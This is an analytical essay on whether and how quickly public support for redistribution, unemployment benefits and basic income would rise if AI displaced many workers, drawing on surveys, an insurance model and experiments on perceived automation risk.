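# How fast public support for redistribution shifts when automation costs people their jobs

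## What has to shift, and how its speed is measured

Public support for redistribution is the share of people who favour taxes and transfers that move income from richer to poorer people. Political scientists and economists have long studied how it changes when people lose work, mostly because of recessions, trade and factory closures. Artificial intelligence (AI) could leave less time for public opinion to change. If AI displaced a tenth of workers within a few years, would voters accept income support soon enough to help them?

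Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right number, but it is close to a published estimate. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports estimates by Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs. Briggs calculates that if AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, up to 9% of workers could lose their current jobs along the way, and slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. He had earlier estimated that the 9% would be about 15 million Americans over a decade. A decade is longer than "a few years", but the losses could be concentrated in downturns, because Briggs also found that companies tend to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good times and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020.

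The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official US jobs release, reports 163.6 million people in work and 7.1 million unemployed in October 2026. If a tenth of those in work, 16.4 million people, lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would rise from 4.1% of the labour force to about 13.7%. The real rate would be lower, because some people would find work quickly and others would stop looking and no longer be counted as unemployed. The Bureau counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have searched for it in the past four weeks, or are waiting for an employer to recall them. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job.

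### The terms

The US government redistributes, in the sense above, when it spends income-tax revenue on food assistance for poor households. Social insurance overlaps with redistribution but is distinct from it. It covers public schemes, usually funded by contributions, that pay people who lose income through unemployment, old age, illness or parenthood. In American unemployment insurance, for example, employers pay a payroll tax, and workers who lose their jobs draw a weekly benefit for a limited time.

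Income support is the broadest term and covers any public cash payment that replaces or supplements earnings. It includes unemployment benefit, means-tested benefits and universal basic income (UBI). Means-tested benefits go only to people with little money. An example is Supplemental Security Income, which the US government pays to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. UBI is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test. Alaska's yearly dividend, which the state pays to nearly all residents from a fund built on oil revenue, comes close to a UBI but is far too small to live on.

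An automation shock is a fall in demand for certain workers' labour, within months or a few years, because machines or software take over their tasks. Photo processors, for example, lost nearly 60% of their jobs in five years, according to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese-language account of the same Goldman research. The average loss across 25 occupations that technology hit hard, including typists, travel agents and telephone operators, was about 25%.

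A poll showing that people support one of these policies is weak evidence that they support another. A bookkeeper who fears for her job may want a bigger unemployment benefit, since she might soon draw it, but not want more money to go to the poor. Her neighbour may want to tax the rich but still think UBI is a waste.

### Four things that move at different speeds

Of the several things people may mean by public support, attitudes in surveys shift fastest, because a respondent can change her answer from one month to the next without giving anything up. Votes on a concrete proposal are harder to shift, because a ballot measure specifies an amount, who gets it and usually a tax to pay for it, and opponents can campaign against each of these.

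Passing laws depends on legislators, who have their own calendars and coalitions. They can go years without passing a policy that most voters like, but in an emergency they can pass one that no pollster has asked about. Payments depend on an agency, which has to work out who qualifies, find those people and send the money. A contributory scheme may also require years of contributions before anyone can draw a benefit.

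Public support for redistribution doesn't help a household that has lost its wages until the payments arrive. Suppose a majority forms two years after the layoffs begin, wins a vote a year later, and gets its law a year after that, with the first payments going out the following year. The households would have waited five years for money, even though opinion moved rather fast.

Support can also fall after a government starts paying benefits, because some voters decide that it now does enough and stop asking for more. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response. A drop in support in polls taken after a new benefit may therefore reflect satisfaction rather than opposition to redistribution.

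### Percentage points per year

From here on, speed is the change in the share of people in favour divided by the years it took, in percentage points per year. If 40% favour a higher unemployment benefit in 2027 and 46% favour it in 2030, support has risen 6 points in three years, or 2 points per year.

Measuring the shift in percentage points per year lets us check whether support grows soon enough. A proposal that has 45% support and needs 50% gets there in five years at 1 point per year, and in twenty years at a quarter of a point per year. If the job losses arrive over three years, support has to grow by about 1.7 points per year to reach 50% in that time.

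A speed in points per year is an average of the net change in support. A rise of six points in six years could be a steady climb, or a jump in the first year with no change afterwards. A net gain of two points could mean that 2% of people changed their minds, or that 12% moved towards support and 10% moved away from it. To tell these apart, researchers need a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly.

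Chance can also throw off the measured difference between two separate random samples of 1,000 people each by about 4 points in either direction. That error is less than half a point per year if the surveys are ten years apart, but almost 9 points per year if they are six months apart, which is enough to hide a real change of 2 points per year.

Question wording can distort the results more than the sample does. Pew Research Center's polling guide, *Writing Survey Questions*, notes that far more people favour expanding "assistance to the poor" than favour expanding "welfare". In older American surveys the gap averaged 39 percentage points, and support for help to "the unemployed" averaged 12 points higher than support for "welfare". A pollster who asked about welfare one year and assistance to the poor the next could record a 39-point rise in a year even if nobody had changed their mind.

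Mentioning a drawback in the question has a similar effect. In January 2003 Pew asked Americans about military action in Iraq, and 68% were in favour. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, only 43% were. There is no reason to expect a drop of the same size when a question about income support mentions taxes, but it could plausibly lower support in the same way, by bringing to mind something people had not weighed when they answered the shorter question. Neither version measures the "true" level of support, but the one that mentions the cost is probably the better guide to a referendum, where a campaign will bring up the cost anyway.

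Measured support also depends on how a poll treats people who have no view. Suppose that out of 100 respondents, 40 favour a basic income, 35 oppose it and 25 don't know. If the pollster removes the "don't know" option and the undecided split evenly, support rises to about 52, a majority. Pew had a similar problem when it moved its American surveys from telephone to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020. Trends tended to break more sharply on questions where people had volunteered answers such as "don't know" over the phone than on other questions.

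Even when a question's wording stays the same, people's answers can change depending on which questions come before it. Pew found 88% of people dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when it had just asked them about President Bush's performance, and 78% when it had not. Asking several questions about AI layoffs before one about income support may well raise measured support in a similar way.

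Pollsters can measure the speed of a shift despite wording effects by asking the identical question every time, in the same place in the questionnaire and by the same method. The wording then raises or lowers both readings by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. The correction is imperfect because a word like "welfare" can itself gain or lose stigma over twenty years. The wording still affects the measured level of support, which matters for a proposal near 50%, where the level decides which side wins.

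### The expectation as eight premises

The common expectation sounds like a single claim: people lose their jobs, so they vote for help. Spelled out, it needs eight.

1. **People at risk want more public insurance.** Someone whose job a machine could do has a selfish reason to want a better safety net. Whether she does want one is a matter for evidence.
2. **They see the risk and blame technology.** A clerk who thinks his job is safe, or who blames immigration or bad management for losing it, has no reason to connect automation with benefits.
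3. **They want income support and not something else.** They might prefer retraining, public jobs, a tax on AI firms or slower technology.
4. **Losing a job changes views lastingly.** If people drift back to their old opinions once they find work, each round of layoffs adds supporters only for a while.
5. **Personal changes add up nationally.** A change in the people who lose their jobs has to show up in the opinion of the whole electorate.
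6. **Support survives a vote on a costed proposal.** People who like an idea in a survey have to go on liking it when they see the tax.
7. **Votes and opinion become law and payments.** Legislators have to act, and agencies have to deliver.
8. **All this happens before serious instability.** Help that comes after unrest, or after a breakdown of ordinary politics, has come too late for the purpose.

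The fifth is harder to meet than it looks, because a tenth of American workers is only about 6% of the population aged 16 and over. If losing a job made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to favour income support, national support would rise by 0.6 percentage points. A large national shift would also require people who keep their jobs to become more supportive, out of fear or sympathy, and some of them may become less supportive when they think about who will pay.

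An argument with eight premises can easily fail even when each premise looks strong. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the probability that all eight hold would be about 43% (0.9^8). At 80% each, it would be about 17%.

This may be too strict. Voters may support help for other people without feeling at risk themselves, and a government may pay out in a crisis without waiting for opinion to change. A false premise therefore closes one route to income support and slows the process, but help may still come. The next sections test the premises in this order, and a forecast then gives numbers for them.

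### The position in December 2026

Mass unemployment from AI has not happened anywhere. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. A year earlier it was 4.5%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest dip to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000 people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in the same month.

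Employers have attributed few job losses to AI so far. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, puts the firm's count of cuts attributed to AI at 142,393 from January to November 2026. That is roughly one for every 1,150 Americans in work. It is a fifth of all announced cuts, but the total was small, at 692,510, which the firm's own release, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), puts at 41% below the same months of 2025. The count covers planned cuts, and employers choose which reason to give, so the AI figure could be too high or too low.

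The clearer signs are in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu 2026) found no significant jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both results can be true, because Kaymak compared occupations, while Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with those in earlier summers and with other workers.

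Slow hiring may have political effects that the unemployment rate does not capture. A layoff happens on a known date at a known employer, and sometimes comes with a press release that mentions AI. A graduate who sends two hundred applications and hears nothing has much less evidence for deciding whom or what to blame.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. The forecasts Carbonaro collects put US unemployment between 4.1% and 4.5% in 2027. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman's economists expect about one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displacement has a larger effect. Lichtenberg also cites a May 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest.

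With unemployment at 4.0%, opinion has so far responded mainly to job losses that people expect. Researchers can ask workers whether they fear AI and what they want done about it. But they have to infer how those workers would think and vote after losing their jobs to AI, using evidence from plant closures and past recessions, where job losses usually had other causes.

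## Do workers whose jobs can be automated want more redistribution?

In Europe, workers with routine jobs are a few percentage points more likely to support redistribution in general, and unemployment benefits in particular, than other workers with similar pay and schooling. They are not more likely to support basic income. These findings may not apply to workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, because they tend to be better educated and better paid than the workers in these older studies.

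### Redistribution as insurance

Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, use self-interest to explain why workers whose jobs can be automated want more redistribution. Redistribution taxes people in work to pay for benefits to people out of work, so a worker who fears losing her job to a machine has a reason to support it.

A small model shows how strong this motive could be. A worker earns a wage w and loses it with probability p. While she works, she pays a share t of her wage in tax. If she loses her job, she draws a benefit of t × B, where B is a constant, so that doubling the tax rate doubles the benefit. Suppose that her satisfaction (economists call it utility) grows with the logarithm of her income, which means that a 1% rise is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. Her expected utility is then

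(1 − p) × ln(w(1 − t)) + p × ln(tB)

A slightly higher tax takes (1 − p)/(1 − t) from her expected utility and adds p/t. The two are equal when t = p, so that is the tax rate she wants, whatever her wage or B. If she thinks she has a 5% chance of losing her job, she wants a tax of 5%. If she comes to think the chance is 15%, she wants 15%.

People may be more averse to losing income than logarithmic utility implies. If so, and if everyone gets the same flat benefit, high earners want more insurance than low earners who face the same risk. The benefit is worth the same to both groups, but raising the tax rate by one percentage point hurts high earners less. It takes more money from them, but each pound matters less to them. These two effects cancel out under logarithmic utility, and the second is larger when risk aversion is stronger.

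The table shows results for a utility of −1/income, a common way to represent stronger risk aversion, and a workforce with 5% unemployed. There are then 95 taxpayers supporting 5 claimants, so B is 19 times the average wage. The preferred rate solves t/(1 − t) = √(p/(1 − p) × w/B).

| Wage | Preferred tax at 5% risk | Preferred tax at 15% risk | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 3.6% | 6.4% | 2.8 |
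| Average | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8 |
| 1.75 times the average | 6.5% | 11.3% | 4.8 |

The average earner's preferred tax rate less than triples here because a 5% tax already replaces her full take-home pay, and a cautious worker places less value on benefits above that level. But if 15% of all workers lost their jobs, the same tax would have to support three times as many people, and she would again want the full 15% rate.

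The model doesn't account for how taxes can discourage work. It also treats redistribution purely as insurance, although redistribution moves money from rich to poor even when nobody loses a job. In an older model by Meltzer and Richard, voters consider only their current income, and those who earn more than the average want no redistribution. Thewissen and Rueda combine the insurance and current-income motives. They expect richer people to want less redistribution overall, but to react more strongly to the risk of automation because they have more to lose.

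Thewissen and Rueda's argument departs from two earlier ones about insurance. Moene and Wallerstein held that people want more insurance as their income rises, as they do with most goods. Iversen and Soskice held that workers whose skills fit few other jobs want more insurance because they would struggle to find new work. Thewissen and Rueda add that workers' chance of losing their job depends on how routine it is.

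### How researchers score exposure

The p in the model is the risk a worker believes she faces. Most studies instead use a score for her occupation, usually routine task intensity (RTI), which measures how far the work consists of repetitive, rule-based tasks. Researchers took ratings of each occupation's routine, manual and abstract tasks from an American dictionary of occupations and calculated

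RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

They then rescaled the result to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among the European occupations that Thewissen and Rueda list, office clerks have the highest score, 2.24, and general managers the lowest, −1.52. Machine operators and assemblers score 0.49. Routine jobs can still require skill. Bookkeeping, for example, takes training but follows rules that a computer can also follow.

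*Automation and the future of the welfare state* (Dermont and Weisstanner, 2020) traces the ratings to the late 1970s. Drivers score −1.50, which rates them almost as safe from automation as general managers, even though several companies now run taxis without drivers.

Frey and Osborne instead estimated the probability that computers will take over each occupation. Their scores only partly agree with RTI (the correlation is 0.61). In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked workers how often they did ten tasks that machines are unlikely to take over. This method can give two bookkeepers different scores, for example if one spends her day with clients and the other with spreadsheets.

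Generative AI changes the ranking more, because programs that write text and code can do non-routine work. Julian Jacobs of Oxford and Google DeepMind notes in *What is Work For?* (2026) that AI exposure covers both routine and non-routine cognitive work, so how routine a job is may be a poorer guide to its exposure. To build the newer scores, raters (often language models) take each task or ability that an occupation requires and judge how much of it an AI system could handle.

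*Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market* (Nurski and Ruer, 2024) applies two measures of exposure, one based on tasks and one on abilities, to European labour force data. On both measures, women, highly educated people and younger people held the more exposed jobs. For Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) puts higher managers, professionals and technical workers at the 69th percentile of exposure on average. Workers in skilled trades, personal services and sales are at the 29th, and operatives, elementary workers and customer service workers are at the 14th.

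Some occupations have therefore switched between high and low exposure. Machine operators have an above-average RTI but are among the workers least exposed to generative AI. The professional group that includes software developers has an RTI of −0.82, well below average, while IT professionals are near the top of the British AI ranking. Office clerks are exposed by both measures, so the older evidence applies most directly to them.

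Other recent measures are based on what people use AI for. Anthropic built one from millions of conversations with its model Claude. Its results depend on who chooses to use Claude, a problem that *Who Uses AI?* (2026) examines. No exposure score can show whether an employer will replace a worker or keep her and expect her to get more done.

### What European surveys found

Thewissen and Rueda used answers from 64,639 people in 17 western European countries, collected between 2002 and 2012 by the European Social Survey, which asks samples of people across Europe the same questions every two years. Interviewers asked whether people agreed that "the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels", and 65% did.

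People were 1.8 percentage points more likely to agree for each extra unit of RTI, after controlling for their income, years of schooling, age, sex, union membership, religiosity and unemployment, as well as national social spending and unemployment. Office clerks score 3.76 units higher than general managers, so a clerk would be about 7 percentage points more likely to agree than an otherwise similar manager.

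The link was stronger among the better paid, as the model predicts. A unit of RTI added 1.2 points for someone on half the average income, 1.7 points at the average, and 2.4 points at 1.75 times the average. But higher income also reduced support directly. Going from half the average income to 1.5 times the average lowered support by 0.18 on the survey's five-point scale, while going from the least routine occupation to the most routine raised it by 0.16.

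Dermont and Weisstanner repeated the analysis with answers from 21 countries in 2016 and 2017, when the survey also asked about basic income. The interviewers described a scheme that would cover essential living costs, replace many other benefits and be funded by taxes. The result for redistribution was almost the same as before. Support for basic income was not linked to having a routine job. People in routine jobs were slightly less keen on it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

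One reason may be that routine workers tend to earn mid-level wages and have a stake in existing benefits, some of which a basic income would replace. Another is that many people had not made up their minds. About 7% answered "don't know", and most of the rest avoided the strongest answers. Even in Switzerland, which had voted on a basic income three months before the interviews began, few people held a strong view.

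The unemployed, however, were much more likely than others to favour a basic income. Dermont and Weisstanner take this to mean that people become more supportive once they have lost a job. That is plausible, but testing it would require a panel survey.

A task-based score gives similar results in the 2016 data. Among people in work, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.4 points more support for redistribution and no difference in support for basic income. It was also associated with about 4 points less support for spending more on training the unemployed. Under the proposal in that question, the money would come from unemployment benefits, so respondents may have been defending benefits more than opposing training. The link between risk and support for redistribution was stronger in countries that spent less on social programmes. American workers might therefore react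 more strongly than Europeans, but the survey did not include them.

Kurer and Häusermann (2022), in *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation*, came closer to measuring the p in the model. In late 2018, they asked 6,960 people in paid work in eight western European countries, including Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Spain, to estimate the chance that technology would take over their job within ten years. Those who gave higher estimates were more likely to want higher unemployment benefits, but no more likely to want more spending on education or on helping the long-term unemployed back into work.

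To see how people would make trade-offs, Kurer and Häusermann also had them divide 100 points among six areas of social policy, and asked separately whether they would accept lower pensions in return for higher unemployment benefits. The pattern held on both measures, but the effect was small, about as large as that of age and somewhat smaller than that of income.

Gallego and colleagues found no such link in Spain. They surveyed 3,100 people in the workforce online in November and December 2018, and asked about higher unemployment benefits and about more spending on public services and social benefits. Support for either was unrelated to RTI, to the task-based score and to how worried people were about technology. But the most worried people favoured slowing technology down more than the least worried did, by 28 points on a 100-point scale.

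The Spanish result is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. The researchers asked only a third of the sample about their worries and ran these analyses on that third, about 1,000 people. Going from the lowest RTI to the highest raised support for unemployment benefits by 1 point out of 100, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Thewissen and Rueda's estimate is about 4 points when converted to the same scale, and the Spanish survey was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from none.

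The questions also differed: both Spanish questions mentioned higher taxes, while the European Social Survey's question about income differences did not. Both sets of results could be right if exposed workers want more redistribution only when higher taxes aren't mentioned.

### The job or the person

People choose their occupations, so clerks may have favoured redistribution before they became clerks. Thewissen and Rueda argue that this choice should hide the link between automation risk and support for redistribution rather than create it. Cautious people who want a strong safety net would also look for safe jobs, leaving the risky ones to people who care less about insurance.

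I find the reply only partly convincing on its own terms, because caution is not the only thing that sorts people into jobs.

For example, growing up in a working-class family may lead someone both to support redistribution and to take a routine job.

van Hoorn (2018), in *The Political Economy of Automation*, found a way to test this. He looked at the occupation of each person's spouse or partner, while holding the person's own occupation constant. People whose partners had jobs that machines could do also wanted more redistribution. This fits the insurance argument, because a household loses income whichever of its members loses a job. It doesn't settle the matter, since people often marry someone with a similar background and similar politics.

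People's jobs may also shape their views for reasons unrelated to risk. Kitschelt and Rehm argue that people who have authority at work come to value material incentives and so oppose redistribution. If people gradually came to favour redistribution through doing routine work, the link between RTI and support for redistribution should be stronger among older workers, who have usually worked longer. Thewissen and Rueda found no difference by age. To check whether routine workers simply differed from others in their general attitudes, they also tested whether RTI predicted trust in the police or the legal system, and found that it did not.

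Education is a more serious rival explanation, because routine workers have somewhat less schooling, and people with less schooling favour redistribution more. Without controls, a one-unit increase in routine task intensity (RTI) is associated with 0.085 points more support on the five-point scale. This falls to 0.067 after controlling for income, and to 0.042 after also controlling for schooling and other personal characteristics. Together, these factors account for about half of the original association.

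Adding social class lowers the estimate to 0.028, and adding the unemployment rate in the person's broad occupational group instead lowers it to 0.024. The unemployment adjustment probably goes too far. If automation makes clerks want insurance by putting other clerks out of work, then holding unemployment among clerks constant removes part of the effect under study. The estimate stays above zero in every version the researchers tried.

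The remaining effect is small compared with the tripling in the model. Thewissen and Rueda point out that it is still more than twice the effect of having skills that fit few other jobs, and not far below that of education. The survey question may also understate the reaction. A clerk who already agreed that the government should reduce income differences will give the same answer after her risk triples, even if she now wants three times the benefit. In a referendum, though, the number of people who say yes matters more than how much redistribution each of them wants.

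### When the exposed workers are professionals

The relationship may be reversed for AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combines survey and experimental data from western Europe and finds that workers in occupations more exposed to AI support redistribution less. They are also less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that many exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and raise their pay.

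This is consistent with the insurance model. A high exposure score raises a worker's preferred tax only if she takes it as a sign that she could lose her job. A lawyer who expects AI to bring her more clients has no new reason to want insurance, and if she expects to earn more, she has a reason to want lower taxes.

People who do expect to lose from AI are not clearly more in favour of redistribution, which is harder to explain. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 24% of British workers expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training.

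Jacobs sorted 1,498 British workers by what they chiefly valued in their jobs, and found a link between perceived risk from AI and support for redistribution in only some groups. Among those who valued the company of colleagues, workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them supported redistribution more. A difference of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a difference of 0.12 standard deviations in support. Workers who valued status showed a similar but less certain pattern. There was no clear link among those who worked mainly for the money, although they already leaned furthest towards redistribution.

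Support might also change without any change in perceived risk. In a British online experiment, people who had used generative AI felt no more at risk than others but were more supportive of progressive social policy (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, *Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024).

Professionals could still come to want more redistribution if they began losing their jobs to AI. In Kurer and Häusermann's survey, highly skilled people who felt threatened wanted higher unemployment benefits at least as much as less skilled people who felt threatened. Thewissen and Rueda's results by income suggest the same. But both studies predate generative AI, and there have not yet been mass layoffs of professionals to test the idea.

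### Why a gap is not a speed

All these surveys compare different people. The 7-point gap between a clerk and a manager is a difference between two occupations, so it cannot be converted into a rate of change over time. Thewissen and Rueda's data cover ten years, but they cannot show how a clerk's views change as software gets better at her job, because RTI gives an occupation the same score in every year and every country. Support for redistribution rose between 2002 and 2012 in routine and non-routine occupations alike, so exposure to automation is unlikely to be the main reason.

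The same 7-point difference could appear if clerks changed their minds within weeks of new software arriving in the office, if they changed them slowly over a twenty-year career, or if they never changed their minds and people who favoured redistribution were more likely to become clerks.

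## Do people see automation coming, and do they blame it?

Most people expect machines to destroy jobs, but far fewer expect to lose their own. Telling workers about the threat in experiments has mostly failed to raise their support for redistribution. The clearest exception is people who learn that their own risk is much higher than they thought. Some people harmed by technology blame trade or immigration, and so want tariffs or border controls. But people who hear that technology is the cause don't generally ask for more income support either.

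### How closely fear follows exposure

Most workers have never seen the exposure score for their occupation. Under the insurance model, their views on benefits should shift with the risk they perceive.

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They asked how likely respondents were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35%, but 18% of respondents saw no risk and 38% put the risk above 50%. People who had not finished high school gave an average of 56%, compared with 32% for college graduates.

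*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked only about generative AI and the next two years. In March 2026, US workers put their chance of losing their job to it at 20% on average. If that risk stayed the same in each two-year period, it would add up to 67% over ten years (1 − 0.8^5), almost double the figure from 2022. Fear may have risen that much, but people may also give similar answers whatever period the question specifies.

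Workers in occupations with high AI exposure scores put their risk of losing their job at 21% on average, and those in less exposed occupations put it at 16%. This gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. Roughly half of all workers thought the risk was below 5%, while a few were certain they would lose their job.

Workers' fears matched their exposure no better in 2022. Food preparation workers were the most fearful, followed by those in factory production and transport, although manual and service jobs like these score low on exposure to generative AI. Workers under 40 in the top tenth of earnings were an exception. They put their risk at nearly 50%, while older workers who earned as much put it below 30%.

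Using AI seems to make people more afraid of losing their jobs. Workers who used it on the job put their chance of job loss at 25%, compared with 18% among other workers. Among users in the same broad occupation, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do the core of their work. But workers who already fear for their jobs may also take up AI to protect them.

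Workers who ignore a high exposure score aren't necessarily wrong. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) showed German tax advisers official estimates that computers could already do 100% of tax clerks' core tasks and 62% of the advisers' own. The advisers had guessed lower and revised their estimates upwards, especially for clerks, but they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff. Hartley and colleagues also found no clear rise in layoffs, or fall in job postings, in the occupations most exposed to AI, so layoffs have so far been fewer than workers feared.

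Many more people expect machines to take jobs in general than expect to lose their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that about 66% of the 11,418 people they surveyed in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Few of them knew much about AI. Only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work from a list of three, fewer than would have done so by guessing.

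### When the risk is worse than people thought

In Golin and Rauh's survey, workers who saw no risk of being replaced by a machine wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain of it wanted a rate of about a third. The insurance model predicts this pattern, but people who favour redistribution may be more pessimistic about their jobs for other reasons.

To test whether fear changes people's views, Golin and Rauh ran an experiment within the survey. They showed a random half of the workers an estimate of the risk in their occupation next to their own answer. The comparison was in red if the estimate was higher and in green if it was lower. The estimates were average answers from workers in the same occupation in a 2020 survey, not forecasts. Some participants were told that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar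 jobs, but the stated source made no clear difference.

The researchers combined answers about taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income into an index of support for redistribution. Seeing any estimate raised the index by about 0.06 standard deviations, and every 10 points of bad news raised it by about a further 0.02. At that rate, a surprise of 100 points would add 0.22 standard deviations. Yet workers who were certain they would be replaced scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar workers who saw no risk.

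The true effect of fear probably lies between 0.22 and 0.87. The higher figure may partly reflect other differences between fearful and confident workers. The lower figure is too low if people didn't fully believe what they read. A worker who reads that others in her occupation put the risk at 60% may raise her own estimate by only a few points.

Very bad news had a much larger effect. Workers who saw an estimate at least 50 points above their own scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the index. Their preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points, and the basic income they wanted roughly doubled. Good news did not clearly lower scores on the index, but very good news did lower support for spending on retraining and on income support for the poor.

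Bad news also made people more interested in joining a union but less interested in voting. A surprise of 100 points raised the share who did not intend to vote in the next presidential election by about 5 percentage points. If fear makes people support redistribution but also keeps them from voting, it will help a ballot measure less than polls suggest.

### Why other experiments found no change

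In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it. Haslberger and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the information participants received changed their beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences, whether it concerned workers in general or their own job.

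Part of the contrast may come from how surprising the information was. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, slightly more than half of the treated workers got bad news and the rest got good news, so the average surprise was only 2.4 points. That would raise average support by about 0.005 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.024), far too little to detect. The effect shows up only when researchers compare people who were surprised by different amounts.

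Information about the whole economy may also fail to change how people see their own jobs. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 experiment by Ladreit in which people revised their view of the risk to workers in general but not to their own occupation, and their policy preferences stayed the same.

Arntz and colleagues gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labour market. The information made them less worried on average, but their demand for policy moved in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. An average across everyone would hide much of this change in demand.

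Some experiments compare groups in a way that limits what a null result can mean. For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing new technology. One group read a news story about the downsides, in which an employee predicted up to 150 job losses. A second group read that some jobs would be lost and others created, and that prices could fall. A third saw four tables of figures for jobs, wages and prices.

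The information changed people's views of the company. On a five-point scale of fairness, those who read only about costs rated its decision 3.23 on average, compared with 3.37 among those who saw the figures and 3.68 among those who read the vague description. A fall in prices mattered most. The average rating was 3.52 when the tables showed prices halving and 3.19 when prices did not change.

But the three groups gave almost the same answers about social spending, basic income and six other policies, so hearing about the benefits of automation did not weaken support for helping workers. Because every group heard about automation, the result doesn't show whether hearing about it strengthens that support.

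Political rhetoric about automation may raise support for redistribution where information alone does not. In a British experiment by Jeffrey, published in 2021, a simulated automation shock did not by itself raise support. However, Magistro and colleagues report that politicised rhetoric about the shock made people more likely to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which in turn raised their support for redistributive policies. If so, support could rise faster once a party or union takes up the issue than it would from news about layoffs alone.

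Results also depend on the survey questions. Golin and Rauh asked for amounts, such as a tax rate or a monthly payment, while Magistro and colleagues asked only how far people agreed with each policy, which can miss existing supporters who come to want more. Surveys limited to benefits can also miss changes in support for other policies. When Gallego and colleagues drew Spanish workers' attention to the risks of new technology, support rose for slowing the technology down but not for compensating the people it harms.

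### Whom people blame

Wu argues in *Misattributed blame* that many people who oppose globalisation have real economic grievances but are wrong about the cause, and then demand policies that do little to help them. Wu's evidence is descriptive, so it is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that automation turned people against trade.

Politicians have given voters little reason to blame technology. Magistro and colleagues, citing work by Wu and the political scientist Mutz, note that parties have seldom campaigned against technological change. Parties have instead talked about trade and immigration, which tends to stir up resentment of outsiders. In the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston and colleagues found little about AI or automation in party leaders' Facebook posts up to November 2025 or in the main parties' latest election programmes.

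Workers who wrongly blame trade for the loss of their jobs can become less supportive of redistribution because they see tariffs as an alternative to benefits. Suppose a machine operator loses his job to a robot but thinks it went to a foreign factory. A tariff seems to offer him his old job at full pay, while unemployment benefit would replace only part of his wage for a limited time. The more he trusts the tariff to work, the less he thinks he needs the benefit. The tariff won't bring his job back, but it could take him years to find that out.

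Correcting people's views about what causes job losses may not be enough to change the policies they support. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people in Zhang's studies kept opposing trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs.

Di Tella and Rodrik tested the role of blame more directly by varying the cause of job losses at an imaginary firm. According to Magistro and colleagues, both trade and automation increased support for import protection, though trade had the stronger effect. Neither increased demand for government transfers. Respondents still preferred unemployment compensation and retraining to import protection by a wide margin, so a dislike of transfers doesn't explain the result.

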